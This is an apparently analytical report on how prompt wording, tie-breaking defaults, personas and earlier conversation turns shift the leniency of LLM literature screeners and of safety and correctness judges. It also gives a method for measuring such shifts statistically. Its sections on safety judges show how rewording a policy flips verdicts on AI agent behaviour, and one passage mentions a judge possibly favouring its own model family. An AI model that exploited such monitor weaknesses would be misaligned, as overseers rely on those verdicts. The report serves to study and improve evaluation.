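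GPT-4o kept 37 of the 38 records that human reviewers had kept, and 59 that they had not, for a specificity of 77%. The one record it missed was not among the review's 13 final trials. In a rare disease, where a single trial can be a large part of the evidence, missing so few records is worth the extra false positives. But Li and colleagues report the "yes" and "maybe" answers as one group, so the effect of the rule is unclear. The rule caused only the false positives that were "maybe" answers, so it made little difference if most of the 59 were "yes".

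*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) used a similar rule with newer models. The scoping review mapped research on how people interpret each other's gaze. Human screeners and models had to mark a record "Unclear" when its title and abstract were not enough for a confident decision, and an "Unclear" counted as kept. The table gives results for 1,131 records, of which 316 were eligible.

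| Screener | Eligible records kept | Other records kept |
|---|---|---|
| One experienced reviewer | 83% | 26% |
| Four trained assistants, a share each | 82% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 records per file | 83% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4, all records in one file | 67% | 22% |
| Gemini 3, about 100 records per file | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3, all records in one file | 66% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1, about 100 records per file | 84% | 46% |

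The screeners applied the shared rule with different thresholds. With files of about 100 records, Gemini 3 kept twice as many ineligible records as GPT-5.4 did and still found fewer eligible ones, so it was both more lenient and worse at telling the two apart. GPT-5.4's sensitivity fell 16 points when it received all the records in one file, although the criteria and the rule for unclear records were the same. Even an exact repeat of its run with smaller files changed the verdict on 94 records, 29 of them eligible. Someone who compares two prompts by running each once could easily mistake such changes for an effect of the wording.

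The shares of eligible records in the table are probably too high. The researchers looked for a record's full text only if at least one of four screeners had kept it: the reviewer, the assistants, or one of the two models with smaller files, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. An eligible paper that all four rejected therefore doesn't count as a miss for any of them. Nobody checked the eligibility of some of the "other" records, either.

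### Thin abstracts

Abstracts sometimes omit a fact that decides eligibility. In six software engineering reviews, Mäntylä and colleagues sorted the disagreements between people and models by cause. When the cause was missing information, models excluded ten papers that people kept and included three that people excluded. Across all disagreements, the split was much more even, with 49 papers kept only by people and 59 kept only by models.

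One of the ten papers was about estimating the effort a software project will take, and was screened for a review of estimates based on expert judgement. Its title and abstract did not mention expert judgement. The human screeners kept it to avoid losing a potentially relevant study, but the model excluded it. The prompt contained only the title, the abstract, the review's criteria and a request for an include-or-exclude decision with a short reason. Reviewers normally include papers when in doubt, but the prompt did not tell the model to do so.

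Thirteen papers is a small sample, and six of the ten exclusions came from a single review, but the results of Adam and colleagues suggest the same pattern. Their models had an average sensitivity of 86.6% with abstracts and 80.5% with titles alone, while specificity rose from 30.9% with abstracts to 46.3% with titles. With less information, the models included fewer papers, both relevant and irrelevant. A careful human screener would instead keep more papers when the title doesn't show whether they are relevant.

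This fits the earlier finding that a forced "no" often means "I don't know". In screening, such a "no" leads to the more serious of the two errors, excluding a relevant paper, which is a good reason to write the human convention into the prompt. It doesn't show how well a model will follow that convention.

### A general lean and a rule for unclear abstracts

The instruction "Be generous and include more papers" can change the verdict on any record, whereas "If the abstract does not show whether a criterion is met, include the paper" should affect only records whose abstracts leave a criterion unclear. The experiment by Sanghera and colleagues is evidence about the first kind of instruction, because each step up changed the prompt's overall bias.

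Unclear abstracts alone can hardly explain why GPT-3.5 included so many records. With the "heavy" prompt, it kept 58% of the ineligible records in the full set. The Cochrane reviewers, who also had reason to keep doubtful records, kept less than 1% of the ineligible ones in their own searches. So most of GPT-3.5's false positives were probably records that an informed person would have excluded after reading the abstract.

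The studies by Li and Figalová had a rule for unclear records, but neither included a run without it. No published screening study seems to compare two prompts that differ only in a sentence about unclear abstracts, so it is unknown how many eligible papers such a sentence saves and how many irrelevant ones it adds.

Figalová and colleagues have published their screening outputs, so a reader could recount every "Unclear" as an exclusion and see how many eligible and ineligible records each model kept only because of the rule. The result might not apply to a prompt that allows only "include" and "exclude", because removing the "Unclear" option may change which records a model treats as doubtful.

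## Safety and correctness judges: strict and lenient wording

Literature screeners can use a lenient threshold because someone reads the included papers again, but a judge model's verdict often goes into a score without anyone reviewing it. A safety judge is given a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". A correctness judge is given a question and an answer, often with the known right answer, and returns "correct" or "incorrect".

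A strict judge lets less pass than a lenient one, so it tends to produce more false positives if TRUE means "unsafe" and fewer if TRUE means "correct".

### One policy in a strict and a lenient version

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested how the wording of a policy affects safety verdicts. They took 300 records of agent behaviour from the ASSEBench benchmark and 200 from another benchmark, R-Judge. Each ASSEBench record has two human labels, one from a strict labelling protocol and one from a lenient one. The researchers called a record clear if its two labels agreed and ambiguous if they differed. Four of the five judges were cheap models of the kind developers use for bulk grading, and the fifth, GPT-5.6-sol, was a larger frontier model.

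The strict and lenient policies covered the same six kinds of misconduct, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing user data without authorization. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", and its tie-breaking default was to answer "unsafe" when in doubt. The lenient policy used "should avoid" and "clearly and significantly", and its default was to lean toward "safe" in borderline cases. Every judge applied both policies to 200 ASSEBench records, and the table shows how many verdicts changed. For the four cheaper judges, the sample had 150 clear and 50 ambiguous records.

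| Judge | All records | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |

Of the 516 flips, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". Random variation can't explain this. When Weng and colleagues ran the same prompt three times, pairs of runs disagreed on only 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

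The two defaults did more than settle ties, since most of the flips were on clear records. GPT-5.4-mini flipped 123 verdicts, 88 of them on clear records. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 64, and only 17 of those were among the 50 records on which the human labels differed.

A clear record has the same human label under both protocols, so a judge that changes its verdict between the two policies must contradict that label under one of them. GPT-5.4-mini therefore contradicted the human label in at least 29% of its verdicts on clear records, averaged over the two policies. However, the study's policies differed from the benchmark's protocols, and a policy stricter than the strict protocol could justify "unsafe" for a record that people had labelled safe under both protocols.

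The clause on user data shows how much the wording changed. Under the strict policy, sharing data was unsafe unless the user had explicitly authorized that exact recipient. Under the lenient one, it was unsafe only if clear evidence showed that the user had not authorized the recipient, or if the disclosure caused significant harm. A record that doesn't mention authorization is therefore unsafe under the strict policy and probably safe under the lenient one, because the verdict depends on which answer requires evidence, as it did with the veterans' contracts.

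The whole policy changed at once, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the sentence about doubtful cases. A separate test compared an ordinary policy with a version that mainly softened the verbs, from "must not" to "should avoid". After subtracting random variation between runs, the softer wording changed at most 6% of any judge's verdicts. Softer verbs alone are unlikely to explain why 32% to 71% of verdicts flipped when the whole policy changed, although the ordinary policy was presumably less extreme than the strict one. The other possible causes are the requirements for clear evidence and significant harm, and the default for doubtful cases.

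### Rewording that keeps the meaning

Weng and colleagues also rewrote the ordinary policy in ways that should not affect any verdict. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, and a rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found every point unchanged. Two of the points bear directly on unclear cases. The "default rule" is the verdict that applies when it is uncertain whether a clause has been broken, and the "burden of proof" is who has to justify the behaviour. The other four were the force of the verbs, the range of behaviour covered, the exceptions, and the implied level of risk.

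The equivalent rewrites changed the grammar, replaced words with synonyms, or moved an exception to the front. Together, they flipped 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond random variation for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6-sol showed no reliable effect. Moving an exception had the largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 (9.1%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (6.4%).

In one record, an agent republished copyrighted material from a public-health website, and both human labels were "safe". Under the original policy, DeepSeek-V3.2 also answered "safe" in all three runs. When the exception was moved to the front, the model answered "unsafe" and cited a rule against sharing private information without authorization, even though the material was already public. It also answered "unsafe" when the policy was reworded with synonyms. The model may have given more weight to authorization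 after the rewording, but a judge's stated reason isn't reliable evidence of what caused its verdict.

Another rewrite described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Weng and colleagues do not count it as equivalent, because it can change which verdict the policy favours in borderline cases. The rewrite made GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash more likely to answer "safe". Only the GPT-5.4-mini result (p = 0.003) would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four judges; the other two p-values were 0.039 and 0.049.

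These two kinds of rewrite differ only slightly. The paper illustrates both with a clause that forbids sharing private information without verified authorization. The version with the moved exception begins with the statement that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified the authorization. The version with safe behaviour first begins with the statement that an agent acts appropriately when it verifies authorization. Both put the permitted case first, so part of the effect of moving an exception may come from changing the default. But the copyright record doesn't fit this explanation, because its verdict moved toward "unsafe".

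The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that judges respond with "comparable strength" to real changes of threshold and to cosmetic rewording. The largest effect of any equivalent rewrite was 10.4%, for Gemini 3 Flash after a change of grammar. The same judge flipped 35% of its verdicts between the strict and lenient policies, and the gap was wider for the other judges.

The paper also classifies 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's flips as unreasonable because they occurred on clear records after equivalent rewrites. But this judge changed its verdict no more often after a rewrite than after a plain rerun, so many of those flips are probably random.

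The policy also affected which judge looked most stable. With a second base policy, built from ASSEBench's list of risky behaviours, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four cheaper judges to the most sensitive. The judges responded more consistently to strict and lenient versions, with flip rates between 45% and 60% under the second policy, and between 25% and 71% on a third benchmark, with every flip toward "safe".

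### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Correctness judging should leave less room for interpretation, especially when the judge can see the right answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared 60 judge designs on this task, combining ten models, three prompts of different lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design judged 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to very hard questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam.

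Accuracy was high throughout, ranging from 92.7% to 98.3%. The designs differed much more in leniency, which the paper defines as the share of a judge's errors that are false positives (wrong answers marked correct). Leniency averaged 81% with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Reasoning effort made no clear difference to accuracy or leniency.

The model gpt-oss 120b was nearly as accurate with the long prompt (97.6%) as with the short one (97.9%), but the balance of its errors reversed. The published rates imply that, in 1,200 verdicts with the short prompt, it accepted 16 wrong answers and rejected 9 right ones. With the long prompt, it accepted 4 wrong answers and rejected 25 right ones. Someone using these verdicts to score Gemini 3.1 Pro would get a result 0.6 percentage points too high with the short prompt and 1.8 points too low with the long one, so changing only the judge's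 prompt would lower the measured score by more than two points.

Leniency can also mislead on its own, because it is the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful acceptances, not the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, leniency fell from 83% with the shortest prompt to 29% with the longest because wrongful rejections rose from 4 to 54. The number of wrong answers the judge accepted rose slightly, from 19 to 22.

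The longest prompt required the judge to answer FALSE if any part of an answer was wrong or missing, and to check that the reasoning was sound even when the final result matched. An answer with the right result but a faulty derivation could therefore pass under the shortest prompt and fail under the longest.

This matters because of how the researchers decided which answers were correct. All 60 designs agreed on 429 answers. At least 90% agreed on another 124, and the researchers took the majority verdict as correct. They settled the remaining 47, which they call ambiguous, by hand. The next table gives the ten models' combined errors for each prompt, out of 12,000 verdicts. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

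| Answers | Wrongly accepted, shortest prompt | Wrongly accepted, longest prompt | Wrongly rejected, shortest prompt | Wrongly rejected, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 ambiguous, settled by hand | 297 | 229 | 62 | 87 |
| 124 settled by majority | 33 | 20 | 14 | 139 |
| All 600 | 330 | 249 | 76 | 226 |

The longest prompt improved accuracy on the answers settled by hand, where it prevented 68 wrongful acceptances and added 25 wrongful rejections. Nearly all of its additional wrongful rejections were on answers settled by majority, where a rejection counts as an error if most other designs accepted the answer. Two thirds of the designs used a shorter prompt, so some of these rejections may have been right under the longest prompt's stricter rules.

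The longest prompt also gives a better estimate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall score than the shortest prompt, even though it leads to more errors in total. Its wrongful acceptances and rejections nearly cancel out, so the score is only about 0.2 points too high, compared with about 2.1 points for the shortest prompt. This doesn't help someone who needs the right verdict on each answer.

Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt. On the ambiguous answers, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for designs that differed only in the prompt. Over all 600 answers, the figures were 4.1% and 2.5%. The 36.5% is high partly because an answer counted as ambiguous only if the designs disagreed about it. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient model, and 208 of its 214 errors were wrongful acceptances. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest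 that it may favour answers from another Gemini model.

### A lenient shift that nobody requested

A judge's threshold can also shift when its instructions stay the same. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check step-by-step solutions to math problems. The positive answer is "this solution contains an error", so a false alarm is an error reported in a solution that people had verified as correct.

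In some runs, the conversation included an earlier exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then written a corrected version. Software that uses one model to both find and fix mistakes can easily produce such a history. For comparison, other runs began with an exchange of the same length in which the model only restated a problem in its own words. The request to check the current solution used exactly the same text in both sets of runs.

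The earlier checking and repair lowered the false alarm rate in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the restated problem. The models also caught slightly fewer real errors. With no earlier exchange, Ministral-3-14B reported an error in 69.1% of the correct solutions and 96.9% of the faulty ones. After an earlier repair, it did so in 62.6% and 95.7%. By the usual formulas, the criterion c rose from about −1.18 to −1.02, while sensitivity, d', stayed near 1.4.

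The change in c passed the study's statistical test in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the change in d' passed in none. A small improvement in discrimination could still have gone undetected, because the test was only half as sensitive to changes in d' as to changes in c, and 13 of the 15 estimates of the change in d' were slightly positive.

The shift was useful in this case because these models were far too ready to report errors. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 wrong, 8 defensible on a stricter reading, and 1 probably a labelling mistake in the benchmark. In one false alarm, the model called a multiplication correct and still reported an error in it. The same shift would have worsened a judge that already missed many errors.

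The study also added a sentence explicitly telling the models that such solutions "very rarely contain subtle errors" and that reviewers get more criticism for a needless report than for a missed error. This lowered false alarms by 13.9 points for Ministral and 4.1 for Qwen3.6-27B. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the drop was 1.8 points and could have been chance, but a sentence urging strictness raised its false alarms by 12.3 points. A model that responds to strict wording may therefore respond little to lenient wording.

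For that last model, the earlier repair had a larger effect than the explicit request for leniency. If someone tunes a judge's wording on single items, the judge's threshold may be different in a long conversation that includes repairs.

It isn't clear why the earlier exchange has this effect. *AMEL*, the study of earlier messages in a conversation, found that judgments drift toward the tone of what came before, so an earlier report of an error should lead to more reports. But Ministral's false alarms fell by 4 to 6 points more after an exchange in which it had checked a faulty solution than after one drawn from correct solutions. The results for the other two models were unclear on this point.

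The finding may not apply to every judge. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models in advance because explicit framing barely affected them, and for one of these the earlier repair increased the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points. They tested no closed frontier model. With reasoning on, the two Qwen models wrongly flagged only about 6% of correct solutions. The earlier repair lowered that rate by roughly one point, a proportional reduction similar to the one without reasoning.

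### Strict and lenient personas

Some developers set a judge's strictness by giving it a persona instead of a rule. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave small models (up to 14 billion parameters) six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one that was told to give partial credit and forgive errors. The judges were shown the right answer to each question in mathematics, science or general reasoning, then marked a given answer as correct or incorrect.

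| Judge and length of reply | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, one-word verdict | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, with reasoning | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, one-word verdict | 87.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, one-word verdict | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Phi-4, one-word verdict | 89.6% | 89.8% | 89.3% |

The lenient persona lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy by about ten points, and the strict one lowered Phi-4-mini's by about twelve. Laddha and colleagues believe that LLaMA accepted more wrong answers and Phi rejected more right ones. That is plausible, but the published results for personas include only accuracy, not how many errors were of each kind.

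For the same reason, the stable figures for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 don't prove that the personas didn't change their thresholds. The accuracy of gpt-oss 120b also hardly changed, even though its errors reversed direction. Comparing an answer with a known solution also leaves few doubtful cases, so a moderate threshold shift would change few verdicts. Both personas raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy, which suggests that the added text did something other than make the judge stricter or more lenient.

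Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably make the judges' accuracy more consistent across personas. Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by 1.1 points between personas when it gave one-word verdicts, but by 11.7 points when it reasoned first. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, reasoning reduced the variation from 10.5 points to 6.2.

### Whether a flipped verdict is a mistake

A judge is supposed to apply the policy it receives, so some of its verdicts should flip between a strict and a lenient policy. Weng and colleagues therefore score judges on whether the flips go in the expected direction. All five judges did almost perfectly on this measure.

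This defence is convincing about the direction of the flips, but less so about their number. Weng and colleagues also require the response to be proportionate to the policy change, but their score doesn't measure that. DeepSeek-V3.2 flipped more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku 4.5, yet both scored 1.00 for direction. In the same sample, moving from the strict to the lenient protocol changed the human label on 25% of the records. The comparison is loose because the protocols and the policies differed. Still, the five judges can't all have applied the threshold that the policy writer intended.

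Much of this disagreement probably comes from phrases such as "clearly and significantly", which don't specify how much evidence or harm is enough. Each judge therefore applies its own standard, much as human raters do when they find both answers reasonable. A numerical certainty threshold would be more exact, though models differ in how well they follow one.

The defence also doesn't cover verdicts that flip after edits unrelated to the rules. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, some of them through random variation. Among the four cheaper judges, 35 of the 43 changed verdicts moved toward "unsafe".

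In most of the other cases, the judge did roughly what its instructions implied, and the problem was a threshold that nobody had stated or intended. A team that adds detailed marking rules to improve accuracy may not realise that it has also made the judge stricter. Readers can't interpret a benchmark's figure for the share of unsafe behaviour if the benchmark doesn't publish its policy. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled at least 70.5% of the same 200 records unsafe under the strict policy and at most 29.5% under the lenient one.

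## How to detect and measure the skew

A designer can measure what a tie-breaking default does by giving a model the same labelled items under prompts that differ in one clause, then counting the verdicts that change. Running 500 items three times under each of four prompts takes 6,000 short requests, and labelling the items is usually harder than running the test.

### The labelled sample

The sample needs clear positives, clear negatives and ambiguous items. At least three people who know the subject should label each item separately, using the finished program's definition. They should be allowed to mark both answers as acceptable, because three undecided raters who had to choose might all pick FALSE and make the item look clear. An item is clear if every rater accepts the same single answer. Otherwise it is ambiguous.

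People should decide which items are ambiguous, without any input from the model. Almost any change of prompt has its largest effect on the items where the model is uncertain. If those items were counted as ambiguous, the default would seem to settle only ties, even if people found every one of them easy.

Ambiguous items may be scarce. They made up only about 10% of the benchmark that Weng and colleagues used for their safety judges, so they oversampled these items to half of the 300 records. A designer who oversamples has to report each group separately, because an overall rate would apply only to that artificial mixture. The examples below use 200 clear positives, 200 clear negatives and 100 ambiguous items.

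It also helps to hold back a second sample until the wording is final. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of them physically impossible. Rewording the rule for when to decline, or changing the answer format, led models to reject more of the impossible beams in the original set, but the gain did not carry over consistently to new designs.

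### Four prompts and some repeats

All four prompts contain the same question and definition, and differ only at the end.

| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| No default | Answer TRUE or FALSE. |
| Default TRUE | Answer TRUE or FALSE. If the case is ambiguous, answer TRUE. |
| Default FALSE | Answer TRUE or FALSE. If the case is ambiguous, answer FALSE. |
| Third answer | Answer TRUE, FALSE or UNCLEAR. If the case is ambiguous, answer UNCLEAR. |

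If two prompts differ in more than one clause, the cause of any difference in the answers is uncertain. Gupta and Tanwisuth compared explicit safety prompts with versions that added a fallback, but some of the fallback versions also told the model to carry out harmless analysis of harmful text. They wrote three wordings of every prompt, which is worth copying because it shows whether an effect depends on one phrasing.

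A fifth prompt can test whether any extra sentence would have had the same effect. In one experiment, Yang and Wang compared a sheet of relevant information with a neutral note about formatting with the same word count. This control matters because even irrelevant version numbers changed some safety judges' verdicts.

The test should also use the program's full output format. When Yang and Wang asked Claude Opus 5 for several quantities and an overall status, it accepted 19 of 20 impossible beams. On a new set of designs, it accepted some impossible ones when asked for a full answer, but rejected all of them when asked only whether the design was feasible. A default that works when a prompt asks only for TRUE or FALSE may likewise fail when the prompt also asks for six other fields.

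The designer should run each prompt at least three times with identical settings, because verdicts can vary between runs even at temperature zero. The designer can then subtract the rate at which identical runs disagree from the share of verdicts that change with the prompt. In the study by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash each changed 8% to 9% of their verdicts after rewrites that kept the policy's meaning, but random variation explained most of the changes in GPT-5.4-mini and few of those in Gemini. Increasing the number of runs from three to six changed the estimates of random variation by at most 0.4 percentage points.

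### Reading the pattern

Suppose that the three two-answer prompts give these (invented) results:

| Version | TRUE on 200 clear positives | TRUE on 200 clear negatives | TRUE on 100 ambiguous items | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 160 | 16 | 35 | 2.25 | 0.28 |
| Default TRUE | 180 | 36 | 80 | 2.20 | −0.18 |
| Default FALSE | 150 | 12 | 10 | 2.23 | 0.44 |

The first two columns of counts contain the whole confusion matrix for the clear items, since every item not answered TRUE was answered FALSE. With no default, sensitivity is 0.80 and specificity is 0.92. With a default of TRUE, they are 0.90 and 0.82. The values of d' and c also come from the clear items alone. Ambiguous items have no agreed right answer, so the only thing to report for them is the share of TRUE answers.

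The default of TRUE raised the share of TRUE answers on ambiguous items from 35% to 80%, as intended, but it also changed verdicts on clearly true and clearly false items. Because d' hardly moved while c fell by almost half a standard deviation, the default seems to have shifted the threshold for all items.

If TRUE had become more common only among the ambiguous items, the instruction would only have broken ties. If it had also risen among clear negatives but not clear positives, d' would have dropped to 1.76, which would suggest that the model now treats some items as ambiguous that people find clear. If no column had changed by more than it varies between reruns, the instruction would have had no detectable effect. That can happen because the model ignores the instruction or because it already answered TRUE to nearly every ambiguous item, so the row without a default should be checked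 first.

Comparing the model's answers under the two defaults shows how often it treats an item as ambiguous when people do. If it treated every ambiguous item as ambiguous and followed both instructions, the share of TRUE answers would rise from 0% under the FALSE default to 100% under the TRUE default. Here it rises from 10% to 80%, so the model probably treats about 30 of the 100 items as clear-cut, and changing the tie-breaking default won't change its answers to them.

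The version with a third answer helps explain the changes on clear negatives. Suppose 24 of them went from FALSE to TRUE under the default, and 15 of those get UNCLEAR when that answer is allowed. On those 15, the model followed its instruction but applied a broader definition of ambiguity than the raters did, which a more precise definition or a few examples might fix. The other nine get FALSE even when UNCLEAR is allowed, so the default seems to have lowered the model's threshold for answering TRUE. This split is only an estimate, because offering a third answer can itself change which items the model treats as unclear.

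If the log-probabilities of TRUE and FALSE are available, d' can be calculated without using the verdicts at all. Laubrock used the formula

d' = √2 × z(AUC)

where AUC is the share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive item has the higher score for TRUE. This still works when a model gives nearly every item the same verdict.

Values of d' from different samples are hard to compare, especially when a model makes no mistakes. With the usual adjustment for rates of 0 and 1, a perfect score gives a d' of about 5.6 on 200 positives and 200 negatives but about 4.0 on 20 of each, solely because the number of items differs.

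### Testing whether the change is real

The 200 clear negatives in the example break down as follows:

| | FALSE with default TRUE | TRUE with default TRUE |
|---|---|---|
| FALSE with no default | 160 | 24 |
| TRUE with no default | 4 | 12 |

The false positive rate rises from 16 out of 200 to 36 out of 200, or by 10 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items, asks whether the 24 changes in one direction and the 4 in the other could be chance:

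(24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 400 / 28 = 14.3

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value as high as 14.3 about twice in 10,000. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, which would give 12.9 here. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses an exact version that treats each changed item as a coin flip, which is the safest choice when only a few verdicts change. All three versions lead to the same conclusion in this example.

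The 172 items whose verdict stayed the same don't enter the calculation, because they carry no information about a difference between the prompts. If the designer had compared 16 out of 200 with 36 out of 200 as if they came from separate samples, the statistic would be only 8.8. The paired data also give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points for the increase, which is more useful than the test result for deciding whether the default is worth having.

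Random variation could explain the four changes back to FALSE, even though the instruction favours TRUE. If identical runs disagree on 4% of negatives, about eight of the 200 verdicts would change even without the instruction, roughly four in each direction. These changes tend to cancel out in the net increase of 20.

Rerunning items doesn't enlarge the sample, so three runs on 200 negatives still give a sample of 200. Huang made 1.35 million requests about moral dilemmas but calculated the uncertainty from the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, because more requests only measure the same dilemmas more precisely. A simple solution is to take the majority verdict for each item and run the test on those verdicts. Positives and ambiguous items need separate tests, and the designer should decide beforehand which comparison matters most, because with enough comparisons one will probably look significant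 by chance.

The number of negatives in a test also limits how low a false positive rate it can establish. A model that makes no false positives on 300 negatives could still have an actual rate of about 1%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). On a feed with 10,000 negatives a day, a 1% rate means 100 wrong flags daily. When a model makes no false positives, the upper limit on its rate is about three divided by the number of negatives. Yang and Wang report "no false alarms" for Gemini 3.8 Flash in their feasibility test, but the test included 20 valid designs, so the actual rate could be as high as 14%.

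This rule assumes a random sample of the negatives that the program will be given. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025), a set of recommendations for testing models on literature screening, advises against such binomial calculations because abstracts are not independent of one another. This objection is strong for hand-picked items or several near-copies of one document, but weaker for a random draw from a large pool, where the random selection justifies the calculation.

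Detecting a small change takes more items than most informal tests use. Weng and colleagues calculated that they had a better than 85% chance of detecting an excess flip rate of 5% with 300 records, and an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 7% with 200.

### Checks that separate the causes

The four prompts show how much the default changes but not why the model leaned one way. Asking the reverse question as well helps separate a high threshold for acting from a bias toward the word "no". Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, was a wise choice and whether it was a mistake. A model biased toward "no" will appear to have a high threshold for using tools under the first wording and a low one under the second. The average of the two measured thresholds is its threshold for acting, and half the difference is its bias toward "no".

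In four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance came from a preference for the word itself. The other twelve were still reluctant after correcting for that preference. A designer who saw only the results from the first question might have given all 16 the same default.

Two further checks are swapping the order of the answers and replacing TRUE and FALSE with neutral letters. It is best to run these in every combination with the original and reversed questions, because Huang found biases with a crossed design that reversing the question alone had missed. Two questions, two answer orders and two letter assignments make eight versions. Running each version once on about a hundred items is enough to find a large bias.

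Blank or uninformative inputs show how the model answers when it has no evidence. The designer can send an empty document, "N/A", a page of boilerplate or an extraction record full of "not found", and count how often the model answers TRUE. For a question such as "Is this post an advertisement?", a blank should return FALSE or an error. Testing the Veterans Affairs program with a blank contract would probably have returned "munchable" and revealed the problem before anyone saw the mistake about the ceiling lifts. Sending a cake recipe to the advertisement classifier tests something different, because the recipe contains enough information to justify answering FALSE.

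Finally, the designer needs a random sample from real use. In the invented results, defaulting to TRUE lowers precision on the clear items from 91% to 83%, a loss many people would accept. If only 5% of real items are positive, the same sensitivity and false positive rates give a precision of 34% without the default and 21% with it. A random sample also includes ambiguous items in their natural proportion, and ordinary negatives that nobody would think to put in a test. The designer still needs the constructed sample to measure sensitivity, because 1,000 random items would contain only about 50 positives.

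### Why accuracy and agreement can miss the skew

In the invented results, defaulting to TRUE corrects 20 verdicts on positives but makes 20 on negatives wrong. Accuracy on the clear items stays at 86%, so a dashboard that tracked only accuracy would show no change.

When positives are rare, accuracy can favour a useless model. Madeyski and colleagues give the example of gemma:7b, which reached 96% accuracy in screening 4,496 papers for a medical review by excluding all of them, including the 172 relevant ones. They also reanalysed the verdicts of nine models on 24 software engineering reviews. The next table shows four of these models on the review that the researchers call the most striking, which had 515 relevant and 9,180 irrelevant papers. d' and c are calculated from the published counts.

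| Model | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers kept | Accuracy | Weighted MCC | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | 94.4% | 0.47 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 94.3% | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 0.72 | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 0.23 | 1.1 | −1.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the four models but missed 63% of the relevant papers. GPT-4o missed only 6% and was the best of the four at separating relevant papers from irrelevant ones, but its lower threshold reduced its accuracy by 13 points.

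The weighted MCC in the table is the measure that Madeyski and colleagues recommend. It starts from the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP, TN, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. MCC is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one that guesses. The weighted version multiplies TP and FN by a weight, here 10, as if every relevant paper appeared ten times, because missing a relevant paper does more harm than including an irrelevant one. Ordinary MCC treats the two errors alike. The two versions ranked different models first in 12 of the 22 reviews where they could be compared. In this review, GPT-4.1 mini had the highest ordinary MCC but missed 44% of the relevant papers.

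The researchers say they have no independent reason for a weight of 10. The exact value matters little for choosing between these models, because the ranking changed at a weight below 7 in all 12 reviews, typically at about 2.7.

I find the weighting more convincing than the formula. In another example from Madeyski and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 screened 134 papers at two cut-offs. The lower cut-off kept 35 irrelevant papers and missed 14 relevant ones, while the higher kept 17 and missed 16. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false positive, the weighted totals are 175 and 177, which are nearly equal. Yet weighted MCC is much better for the higher cut-off, at 0.33 against 0.20. Madeyski and colleagues attribute this to 18 more correct exclusions, but these are the same 18 papers as the avoided false positives, which the totals already include. A team that knows roughly how serious each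 kind of error is can simply add up the weighted errors.

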